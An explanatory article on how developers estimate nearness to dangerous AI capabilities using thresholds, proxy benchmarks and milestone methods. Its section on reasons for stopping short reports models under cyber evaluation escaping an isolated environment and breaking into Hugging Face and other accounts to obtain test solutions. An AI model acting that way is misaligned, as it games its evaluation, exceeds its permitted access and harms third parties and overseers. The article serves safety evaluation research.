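# Measuring how close an AI model is to a dangerous capability without fully eliciting it

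## Capability thresholds and why evaluators stop short of them

AI developers test their most advanced models, called frontier models, for a few abilities that could cause very large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, gives the usual list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Developers want warning before a model gains such an ability, so that safeguards are ready. They also have good reasons not to test for it by getting a model to carry out the whole dangerous task. Much of the published work on dangerous capabilities therefore uses partial evidence to estimate how close a model is to having them.

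The estimates matter because companies have tied decisions to them. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that names dangerous capabilities and sets out what the company will do when a model nears or reaches one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The central element is the capability threshold, a written description, set in advance, of the level of ability at which the developer says it must have stronger safeguards.

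### How developers word a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A model is "Critical" if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. Under the framework, it must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

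These thresholds describe real-world outcomes and don't mention test scores. No benchmark defines how many systems count as "many" or what counts as "reasonably hardened". The biological thresholds are even harder to treat as measurements. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A more demanding one concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. Both companies also make comparisons with the past. Anthropic's "otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI compares a novice's prospects with what the tools of 2021 offered. An evaluator who took this wording literally would have to compare a model's effects with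 conditions that no longer exist.

Some thresholds contain numbers. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation. But these conditions concern a company and an industry, so evaluators can't read them directly from a test result.

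Capability thresholds are described in words, so every framework needs a way to judge from test scores whether a model has reached one. OpenAI uses automated tests that "measure proxies". Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance at which the company suspects that a model may have reached the actual capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which can accept them or ask for deeper study. The verdict is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

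### Distance for whom, and in what units

To turn a threshold into a test, evaluators need a threat model, which describes who could cause a given harm, how they could do it, and what now stops them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually build threat models with outside specialists, using historical cases and expert analysis of what models may soon be able to do. The choice of actor matters a great deal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a gate, the point at which a particular actor can cause a particular harm, and a ladder leading up to it, with rungs such as expertise, money, materials and access. A state or a trained specialist already has many of the rungs. A model adds some, and evaluators then need to measure which are still missing. A model that explains uranium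 enrichment supplies no centrifuges or fissile material, so it leaves a novice about as far from a bomb as before, but it could matter more to a government that has both.

"Distance to a dangerous capability" most naturally means missing skill, which is whatever the threat model's actor would still need that neither the actor nor the AI model can supply. The phrase also has other meanings in use.

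Distance can also mean the time until a later model reaches the threshold. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, it planned "early warning evaluations" and committed to running them often enough to have notice before a model reached one. Distance measured in missing skills can differ from distance measured in time. A model that lacks several important skills may still be a few months from the threshold if each new generation picks up skills quickly, while a model that lacks just one may have successors that go on lacking it for years.

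Distance can also be measured as the extra effort needed to get a dangerous capability out of the same model. Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance, through prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. A model that fails at a task with a plain prompt may succeed with better software around it or ten times the computing power. OpenAI regards any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. After a release, outsiders can close this distance without training a new model. For that reason, the Frontier Model Forum mentions leaving some buffer for better techniques, or treating a test result as valid only for a limited period.

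If a model fails a cyber exercise, the developer learns only that the model did not show the skill with the prompts and budget used. The failure does not establish whether a larger budget would have changed the result, or how soon a successor will pass without special help. The developer can watch for that successor by testing more often, but has to put more effort into each test to find out whether the current model could have passed.

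### Ruling out and ruling in

Evaluators distinguish between ruling a capability out (showing that the model lacks it) and ruling it in (showing that the model has it). Much confusion about published results comes from mistaking a failure to rule out a capability for proof that the model has it.

Ruling out a dangerous capability takes less work than ruling one in. If a harm requires several steps, and the actor in the threat model cannot complete one of them without the model's help, then a model that reliably fails to help with that step cannot enable the actor to cause the harm. Evaluators can stop there without testing the other steps, provided they are right about the step and have tried hard enough to elicit help with it. Ruling in a capability takes more, because passing a test of each step in isolation does not show that anyone could combine the steps under real conditions. The surest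 way to show that is the full demonstration that evaluators are trying to avoid.

Developers have therefore been left unsure whether their models are dangerous. Anthropic (2026), explaining a February revision of its policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of practical laboratory work to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had already applied its stronger safeguards despite the uncertainty. One firm can do this on its own, but Anthropic concedes that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other developers or governments to act.

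The cyber example is more recent and resolved faster. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High. OpenAI had not found that Astra met the Critical threshold, but it treated the model as possibly Critical, tightening its security controls and pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the capability 25 days later, on 1 September, after more benchmarks and expert-led assessments.

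### Reasons for stopping short

One reason not to fully elicit a capability is that a complete demonstration can produce something dangerous, such as a working attack on widely used software. In one benchmark run during the testing of Astra, the model discovered and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then had to start disclosing to the software's maintainers. Software flaws can at least be patched, but there is no comparable fix for a sound set of instructions for making a pathogen, so evaluators in biology have even more reason to avoid producing complete instructions.

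The law prevents other tests. OpenAI notes that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified and that both information and equipment are legally controlled, so weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". This is one reason OpenAI lists nuclear capability as a research topic and has no formal threshold for it. The Frontier Model Forum reports legal and safety obstacles to full tests of chemical and biological weapons and of offensive cyber operations. To test OpenAI's Critical threshold literally, a model would have to break into many real critical systems that belong to other people. A literal test of a biological threshold would have novices try to make a weapon, which no ethics board would approve.

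Cost and speed matter a lot in practice. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests, with "periodic deeper dives" to check them, because it is releasing models faster. A developer that ships a new model every few weeks cannot run a laboratory trial on each one.

Testing can also cause damage. In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on a benchmark of cyber capability called ExploitGym. To estimate the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse cyber tasks and ran the test without the filters that block such activity in its public products. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had escaped the test environment, which was meant to be isolated, and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained solutions to the test.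 According to OpenAI, the models were only trying to do well on the benchmark. Security staff at both companies noticed the activity, and Hugging Face contained it on its own systems. OpenAI later reported that the models had also broken into four accounts on four other online services. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

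OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its results) for the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August. It also stopped other research workloads until it could move them to more secure environments, and expanded its monitoring, which took computing power equal to roughly a fifth of that being monitored. The company attributed the slowdown to both the incident and the early signs about Astra, so the whole delay cannot be attributed to a test that went wrong.

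It is debatable how far the incident counts against strong elicitation itself, because some of the fault lay in containment. CSIS cites a timeline according to which OpenAI had found its models exploiting shared infrastructure weeks earlier, fixed the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the intrusion. But it had left those safeguards off to measure the models' capabilities accurately. Leaving them on would have made the evaluation safer but changed what it measured. OpenAI also took the incident as a sign that the abilities its models had shown in tests carry over to real systems, which is hard to establish with a contained benchmark.

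### The cost of testing too gently

All these considerations push evaluators towards milder tests, which can miss a real danger. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may choose to examine more models than they strictly need to, because overlooking a harmful capability has worse consequences than running an unnecessary test.

The simplest way to overlook a dangerous capability is to test only the public version of a model. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will look incapable of fulfilling them, even if a user could unlock the capability by bypassing the refusals or retraining the model slightly. Some developers therefore keep "low-refusal" versions for testing only. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, on its most capable settings and with the best available software around it. If the company plans to release the model's weights (the numbers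 that make up the model, which anyone who has them can modify), the framework also calls for additional training. The aim is to match what the adversary in the threat model could realistically achieve.

An evaluator can hold back either by putting less effort into elicitation or by putting full effort into a safer task than the real one. The published frameworks mostly recommend the second approach, which means pushing the model as hard as an adversary would on a task that would do no harm if the model succeeded. This is probably the best answer to the charge that cautious testing must be weak, but it can fail. The ExploitGym task was a stand-in for real attacks, and models working on it at full effort carried out a real one.

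### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum sorts developers' tests into three kinds, each more realistic, expensive and hazardous than the last. Developers generally move to a more realistic kind when a less realistic one has not ruled out a dangerous capability, but the kinds overlap and developers may run them in parallel.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model that was safe to release without special safeguards, the developer infers that the new one is safe as well. If it scores about the same as a model that needed safeguards, the developer can release it with the same safeguards. The work is mostly automated and takes days. Some developers use similar measurements during training to spot an unexpected jump early. The method is adequate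 for models well behind the frontier, but it is of little use for a model more capable than all earlier ones, because there is no safe precedent to compare it with. It is also less reliable close to a threshold, where a modest rise in score could be real progress towards the dangerous capability. Further away, such a rise is harmless even if the measurement is badly off. Once all the leading models score near the maximum on a benchmark, which evaluators call saturation, the benchmark no longer separates them.

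A bottleneck assessment tests the threat model directly. A bottleneck is a step that experts think currently stops most people from causing the harm, such as practical laboratory skill in the biological case. Evaluators test whether the model gets people past it, often using human experts for comparison. If a novice with the model still performs well below expert level, they treat the bottleneck as intact. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this inference assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. The assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the findings need more investigation.

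The main weakness of testing a bottleneck step is that experts might pick the wrong one, in which case a model could fail the test and still help an attacker by a route that nobody examined. An attacker might also succeed by combining two models that each fail the test alone, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out. New tools might later let a model pass a test it failed at launch.

A threat simulation assessment depends less on picking the right step, because it covers a substantial part of the route at once. In biology, evaluators give novices a safe version of a core sequence of tasks, let some use the model and others only ordinary online resources, and compare how many succeed. In cybersecurity, they let a model work by itself against software in a test environment, where it looks for new flaws and attempts a complete attack. ExploitGym, in which models pursue advanced exploitation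 along complex paths, was roughly this type of test. Simulations also help evaluators interpret the cheaper assessments, since they show what score on a bottleneck test corresponds to real success at the longer task.

The Frontier Model Forum calls these studies the most direct measure of risk widely available, but also "extremely resource intensive". It suggests that developers might run them periodically to gauge the risk from AI models in general, then apply the findings to similar models instead of repeating the study for every release. Success in a trial can overstate the danger, because organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find alone. A trial with few participants can also miss a real effect because of statistical noise. Even the most realistic trial uses a harmless substitute for the weapon or the target,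 because it faces the same legal and safety obstacles that rule out the full test.

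## Safe tasks used in place of dangerous ones

A proxy task is a safe task that evaluators use in place of a dangerous one because it seems to need the same skills. For example, working out why a harmless virus failed to grow takes much the same knowledge as working out why a harmful one failed, and a model can succeed at the harmless task without hurting anyone. Proxies make up a large part of the published evidence on biological risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological testing of eight developers. They found that automatically graded question sets accounted for about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

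### From a threat model to a score

Suppose the threat model is a novice who wants to grow a dangerous virus. An evaluator picks a skill the novice would need but lacks, such as working out why an experiment failed. The evaluator then finds a harmless task that requires the same skill, such as answering questions about failed experiments in ordinary virology, and gives it to models and human experts. The evaluator infers that a model might be able to supply the missing skill if it does as well as the experts or better, and that it cannot if it does far worse.

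Every step of this argument can fail, starting with the threat model. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* that, as far as they know, nobody who designs these benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. The designers reason from past cases, and an attacker with stronger motives may find a route they missed. Ackerman and colleagues also think existing benchmarks concentrate on sophisticated attackers. Small extremist groups would ask simpler questions, and they are more likely to attempt an attack and to benefit from a model's help. The benchmarks also mostly leave out the parts of an attack that have little to do with biology, such as keeping it secret.

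The harmless task may require a different skill from the dangerous one. For example, ProtocolQA, a widely used set of questions about laboratory procedures, tests whether models can find errors that were added to published protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the mistakes people make in real laboratories, and note that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

Even with well-chosen questions, an average score can mislead. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails 75% of a benchmark's questions about practical know-how. If the 25% it gets right happen to add up to fairly complete instructions for one weapons-related task, the low score understates the risk. An average can also exaggerate progress, because when ten or twenty questions all depend on the same ability, a single improvement raises the score on all of them. Ackerman and colleagues propose grouping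 questions by the tasks an attacker would have to complete, and they have begun to do this for bacterial weapons.

### Three sets of biology questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. They cover potentially hazardous knowledge the way a textbook would, and Ho and Berg thought many of them read like a science quiz. This is probably because WMDP was meant to help researchers develop "unlearning", techniques for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. A long list of facts suits that purpose, but it is a much weaker test of whether a model could guide someone through practical work.

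LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is closer to biologists' daily work. It covers reading figures, manipulating DNA sequences, planning cloning experiments and checking protocols (the ProtocolQA part). But it draws on published information about biology in general, and FutureHouse did not design it to measure dangerous skills. When FutureHouse announced *LAB-Bench*, it described benchmarks for wet-lab research (hands-on experiments with biological samples) as still to come.

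Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) much more informative than either. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks from AI, made it to measure how well models can troubleshoot virology experiments. Many questions include images, and many depend on tacit knowledge, which specialists learn in the lab and seldom write down. The question writers tried to make the answers impossible to find on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The VCT does not test manual skill, which a novice may lack even when a model can explain in writing how to save a failing experiment.

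### ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests models with access to tools on three tasks, each corresponding to a step on a possible route to hazardous DNA. In Fragment Design, a model has to design short pieces of DNA that a commercial supplier could make and that will join into a longer sequence. In Screening Evasion, the pieces must also get past the supplier's checks for dangerous sequences. In the Liquid Handling Robot task, the model writes a program that makes a laboratory robot assemble DNA. Software grades the results from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues ran each of eight models ten times on each task.

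For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience. All had worked in molecular biology for at least a year and programmed in Python for at least two. The biologists could not use AI, had up to five hours for each task, and earned $200 for each one they finished. Over 175 hours of work, their mean scores were 0.33 on Fragment Design, 0.22 on Screening Evasion and 0.20 on the robot task. Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on every task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores on the robot task, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on Fragment Design.

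The comparison somewhat overstates the models' ability relative to experts. Between nine and thirteen experts attempted each task, so the averages are rough. The 175 hours average close to five hours per attempt, which suggests that many experts ran up against a time limit that a real attacker wouldn't have. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* adds that motivation varied and that the experts fell behind most consistently on the programming. A biologist who codes slowly isn't necessarily worse at biology. SecureBio therefore suggests that Screening Evasion may be the most relevant of the three measures, since it requires more biological creativity and has no published method to copy. It was also the task on which models did worst and humans were most competitive.

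This task has the least complete data. Liu and colleagues worded the prompt to hide its purpose, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. The published scores leave out refusals, so the claim that all models beat the median expert can hold for at most five of the eight on this task. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on Fragment Design also leaves out refusals, which made up more than half of its attempts. A proxy close enough to the dangerous task to be informative may also be close enough to trigger refusals, and then only a developer can supply a version of the model that will do the test.

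Liu and colleagues checked the robot task in a real laboratory in June 2025, using o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model that was then near the frontier. A human assistant gave the model photographs of the robot's deck and told it where the materials were. It wrote the program, and the assistant passed back any error messages until the program ran. All three attempts produced the intended DNA, which the team confirmed by sequencing.

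Surprisingly, the model did better in the laboratory than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because it did not always test its program in the simulator, whereas the laboratory assistant kept sending it error messages until there were none left. If they are right, the assistant made up for the model's inconsistent testing just by copying out errors. Three successes with one model are decent evidence that the robot task measures a real ability to run a routine procedure, but they don't show whether the other two tasks measure real abilities. SecureBio also describes ABC-Bench as covering a narrow slice of what an attacker would need.

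### Why a high score settles less than a low one

According to Ho and Berg, poor results on these benchmarks are a good sign that a model adds little risk, but good results are highly ambiguous. A proxy measures only one or two of the skills an attacker needs, so an attacker using a model that passes may still lack something else, such as equipment or practice.

A low score rules a capability out only if the proxy is no harder than the real work. In the robot experiment, an evaluator who saw only the simulation would have underrated what o4-mini-high could do with trivial help. An evaluator would also underrate Ackerman and colleagues' hypothetical model, which knows only a quarter of the answers, but the quarter that the real work requires.

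Leading models now rarely score low on these tests. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's latest flagship scored about 61% on the VCT, compared with SecureBio's expert baseline of 21.6%. It did about as well on VCT-v2, a revision that is harder to answer by shortcuts, so test-taking tricks probably don't explain the lead. On most public biology benchmarks, which are easier, models went from below expert level in early 2023 to clearly above it by June 2025, when Ho and Berg judged WMDP and LAB-Bench to be largely saturated.

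A saturated test can't rule out a dangerous capability, because no leading model will fail it. It also can't track progress, because two models with nearly perfect scores might be equally capable or far apart. Near the top of the scale, the quality of the answer key also starts to matter. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) describes some benchmarks as exhausting the "expert consensus" they rely on. Where experts disagree about the right answer, a higher score no longer indicates greater skill.

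The VCT has not saturated, but it has already lost most of its value as evidence that a model is safe. It can still distinguish between models, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The expert average, however, is about forty points below these scores, so evaluators cannot tell what another ten points would mean for a novice in a laboratory, or whether a higher score means more danger.

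Using several proxies does not necessarily give a clearer reading, because a model can move closer to the threshold on one and further from it on another. GPT-6.2 Astra improved modestly on SecureBio's test about human pathogens but did worse on its tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio described the changes as mixed, with no distinct jump in capability, which seems fair.

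Developers usually respond by making the tests harder. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) lists an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, in which a model has to write its own answer, and a virology troubleshooting test with more than one correct option per question. These changes make guessing less effective, but scores on a new version can't be compared directly with years of scores on the old one.

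### Epoch AI's critique and the developers' answers

Ho and Berg concluded that developers' existing tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Besides the problem of saturation, they often could not tell what developers had measured in their private tests. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a dangerous-capability test could help an attacker. But developers also left out harmless details, such as how hard they had worked at elicitation. They also have an incentive to test lightly, because a worrying result brings extra safeguards and delay. Ho and Berg found no published biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek as of June 2025.

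They also asked whether the tests would persuade someone who doubts that AI matters much to biological weapons. Such sceptics mainly object that growing pathogens takes manual skill, which people learn by doing and no question set measures, and that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Existing tests barely addressed either objection.

Ho and Berg think both objections have some merit but that sceptics may overstate them. Expert virologists don't appear to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. So the gap in the tests doesn't show that the risk is small, which is why Ho and Berg largely supported Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, even though they found the evidence of danger weak. I read them as saying that the tests didn't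 settle the question either way, not that the tests were useless.

Anthropic had already conceded much of this in the system card for Claude 4, which Ho and Berg quote. The company wrote that it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the real world. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources such as the internet. Anthropic was relying on a probabilistic model for its best estimates and had funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill.

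OpenAI has moved some of its measurements closer to real laboratory work. *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a molecular cloning procedure 79 times more efficient. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. It used raw data because, according to *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, benchmarks that use charts and images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. This work partly answers the criticism that the tests rely too much on book knowledge. It doesn't address the sceptics' points about a novice's manual skill or access to a laboratory, and developers need trials with human participants to test those.

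### Requiring a proxy to predict something

Evaluators mostly justify a safe proxy task by arguing that it resembles the dangerous one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether results on the proxy predict results on other tasks. Researchers would describe each task with 18 numbers, covering features such as its complexity, the chemistry or biology involved, the tools required and how easily others could detect it. A formula would use these numbers to score how similar two tasks are. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and check how well the result on one predicts the result on the other. A proxy would have to pass this check on similar tasks before anyone used it to draw conclusions about less similar, dangerous ones.

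The paper gives two versions of its standard for proxies, and both are low. In the main text, a proxy needs an R² above 0.25 on tasks held out from the fitting, so it must account for more than a quarter of the variation in results. In the appendix, the minimum is a correlation of 0.25. In the simplest case, R² is the square of the correlation, so a proxy could meet the appendix's standard while accounting for only about 6% of the variation, which would be weak evidence for deciding whether to release a model.

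Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the method with a biological example. They model the probability that a proxy with similarity $S$ to its target will reach the minimum correlation as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 S)}}$$

With $S = 0.78$, $\beta_0 = 0.75$ and $\beta_1 = 1.59$, this comes to 0.88. The paper states that these values are assumed. With the same values, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid, so the example only demonstrates the arithmetic.

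Checking whether a proxy task predicts performance on the target task requires measuring both, and nobody can safely measure performance on the target tasks that matter most. Researchers can therefore validate proxies only up to the most dangerous task they can run, and evaluators have to rely on judgement beyond that. This limited validation would still be an improvement, because a proxy that fails to predict results on a neighbouring harmless task is unlikely to predict them on a harmful one.

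The paper presents no proxy that has met the standard, and the closest evidence from elsewhere doesn't meet it either. ABC-Bench's laboratory check compares one task with its real counterpart, but it uses a single model, so it can't show whether models with higher scores do better in the laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) offers a closer parallel. It reports that gains on HealthBench Professional, a test of AI help for clinicians, predicted gains on other held-out evaluations much better than gains on older versions of the test did. But it gives no figure for the relationship, and medical advice is very different from weapons.

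### Newer proxies for GPT-6.2

As models near the maximum score on the question sets, OpenAI has been trying proxies for scientific originality and independent laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests for its High threshold from those for Critical, and adds further assessments for information. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes the card's descriptions of three exploratory tests.

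Bio-Probe measures whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. The model receives the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports it. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, so the model can't have memorised them. A model with good judgement about experiments could spare someone trying to cause disease many failed ones, but it would be equally useful to someone trying to cure disease. The sample is also small.

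*SciPredict*, a public test of the same skill, shows why Bio-Probe's use of probabilities matters. Frontier models predicted experimental outcomes about as accurately as human experts overall, but they were right only about 20% of the time even when they reported very high confidence. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they thought nobody could answer without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they thought feasible. A researcher can therefore tell which of the experts' predictions to trust and act on. A model with the same average accuracy, but whose confidence didn't show which predictions were likely to be right, would be much less useful to anyone, including an attacker.

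EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can develop new computational methods for problems in biology, including protein stability and gene regulation. OpenAI grades the accuracy of the method's predictions and its novelty separately, so a model that competently applies a standard method can't score well on both. OpenAI reasons that open-ended creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee. This makes the threat model unusually vague, since evaluators can name the skill they are worried about but not the step in an attack that would require it.

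The third test, from Sequitur Research, was a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and then design a way to check its results. The work would take weeks in a real laboratory, and the model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret data with no further guidance. This is much closer to a whole project than a question about a failed experiment is. But the simulation assumed a well-resourced, advanced facility, which the sceptics say an attacker would lack. OpenAI also had no indicative threshold for the test, so it had not decided what score would be cause for concern.

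*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of the card, describes little change on the more established biology tests, with a slight decline on the High-level tests and small net progress on the Critical-level ones. OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version of Astra without safeguards would produce ideas for new biological threats. They reported that the model showed "weakness" and struggled to combine known concepts in creative ways. This fits the pattern in ABC-Bench, where models did worst on the task without a published method. However, the experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, so their findings are weaker evidence of what a skilled biologist could get from the same model.

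### Inventing a training method

A proxy for automated AI research can be a sample of the real work, which is an advantage over proxies in biology. Inventing a single training method is ordinary, harmless research. Developers worry about models doing such work on a large scale with little human involvement.

An evaluator could pick a training method that researchers have just invented and ask a model that has never seen it to find one as good. The model's score would be the share of the human method's gain that its own method achieves, such as 20%.

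The 20% measures the size of an improvement, and there is no reason to expect skill to increase in step with it, so it doesn't show how far the model still has to go. A model might get the first 20% by adjusting well-known settings and then make no further progress until it finds the idea that makes the human method work. Its successors could stay near 20% for several generations and then jump to 100%. The result would also cover only one method, and the same model might do much better or worse on another problem.

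The fraction is no easier to convert into a capability threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns the work of a whole research staff or the pace of AI progress. A company can run many attempts at once, so small gains on many problems might speed up its research more than one complete success would. But someone would have to tell real gains from false ones, and if models can't do this reliably, people would still have to do much of the checking.

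A score of 20% would show only that the model, with the budget and tools it had, did not match human researchers on this problem. Evaluators couldn't keep reusing the test, because later models might learn the human method in training, and their scores would then reflect memory as well as skill. A fair test of each new generation needs a method that is absent from its training data, just as Bio-Probe needs unpublished experiments.

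In July 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of its High threshold for AI self-improvement. In the November card, which Mowshowitz quotes, it judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached that threshold. By OpenAI's assessments, then, the July result did not mean that the threshold was years away.

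## Testing parts of a dangerous task

Most proxies test one skill, but a harmful project needs many skills in succession. Evaluators who can't run the whole project can break it into a sequence of steps and turn some of those into harmless tests. If the model can't help with one of the necessary steps, evaluators can rule the harm out.

Testing the parts also gives evaluators information when a model never completes the whole task. A model that fails all 100 attempts at a long task gets a total score of zero whether it can't do most of the steps or fails only at one near the end.

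### Choosing the steps

Developers choose which steps to test with outside experts, who look for the bottleneck in the threat model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests checking the experts' assumptions in trials with human participants, which seems wise because testing the wrong step is of little use. The right step also depends on the actor, so a list of steps chosen for novices is a poor guide to what a state laboratory still needs.

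*Precursory Capabilities* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, proposes building such lists into safety policy. Precursory capabilities are the smaller abilities that a dangerous one depends on. The paper describes them as "but for" skills, without which the dangerous action would be impossible, and arranges them in zones that lead from basic abilities to a "red line" of unacceptable risk. Developers would tell government institutes as soon as they found such a skill in a model, before releasing the model. Companies could also tie safeguards to these skills instead of waiting for one distant capability threshold. Apollo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum lead developers towards a first agreement on the list, which would help make different companies' warnings comparable.

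The "but for" condition is hard to meet, because someone has to show that every route to the harm requires the skill. The zones also assume that skills come in a certain order. If a model has a skill from a late zone but lacks one from an early zone, it isn't clear how close it is to the red line. Apollo's published example, about models that scheme, is only an illustration and doesn't settle how to place a model with skills out of order.

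### Multiplying the steps together

A list of steps doesn't give the probability that a model completes them all. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, give the usual rule for calculating it. For a task with $n$ steps,

$$P(\text{whole task}) = P(S_1) \times P(S_2 \mid S_1) \times \cdots \times P(S_n \mid S_{n-1})$$

where $S_i$ means completing step $i$, and each term after the first is the probability of completing a step given that the model has completed the one before it.

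Suppose a model passes each of five steps 80% of the time when evaluators test them separately. If the results are independent, the probability of completing all five is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. But success on one step may go with success on the rest, perhaps because some runs begin with a good plan. In the extreme case, every run that passes the first step also passes the other four, and the model completes the whole task 80% of the time. The same five scores are compatible with either answer. (They are even compatible with zero, if a different fifth of the runs fails at each step.)

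Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this rule in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) to estimate success rates that were too low to measure directly. At a success rate of 1 in 400, evaluators need an average of 400 attempts to see one success, and each attempt may take hours. Their tests included cybersecurity, persuasion and self-proliferation (tasks such as setting up the model's own infrastructure or acquiring resources).

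Phuong and colleagues therefore used a series of fallbacks. They first ran the whole task several times. If the model never finished, they divided the task into milestones. They started the model at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, filling in that work from a human-written solution, and then combined the success rates.

*Analyzing DeepMind's probabilistic methods*, a longer account by Højmark's team, shows why it helps to test milestones separately. In its example, a task has two milestones and the model has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each, so it completes the task one time in 400. In 100 full runs, about 95 end at the first milestone and provide no data on the second. There is also a 78% chance that no run succeeds, in which case the estimate is zero. With roughly the same amount of computing, evaluators could test each milestone 100 times, which makes the variance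 of the estimate 9.5 times lower. Each additional milestone helps less, and eight are nearly as good as sixteen.

### An expert who picks the next move

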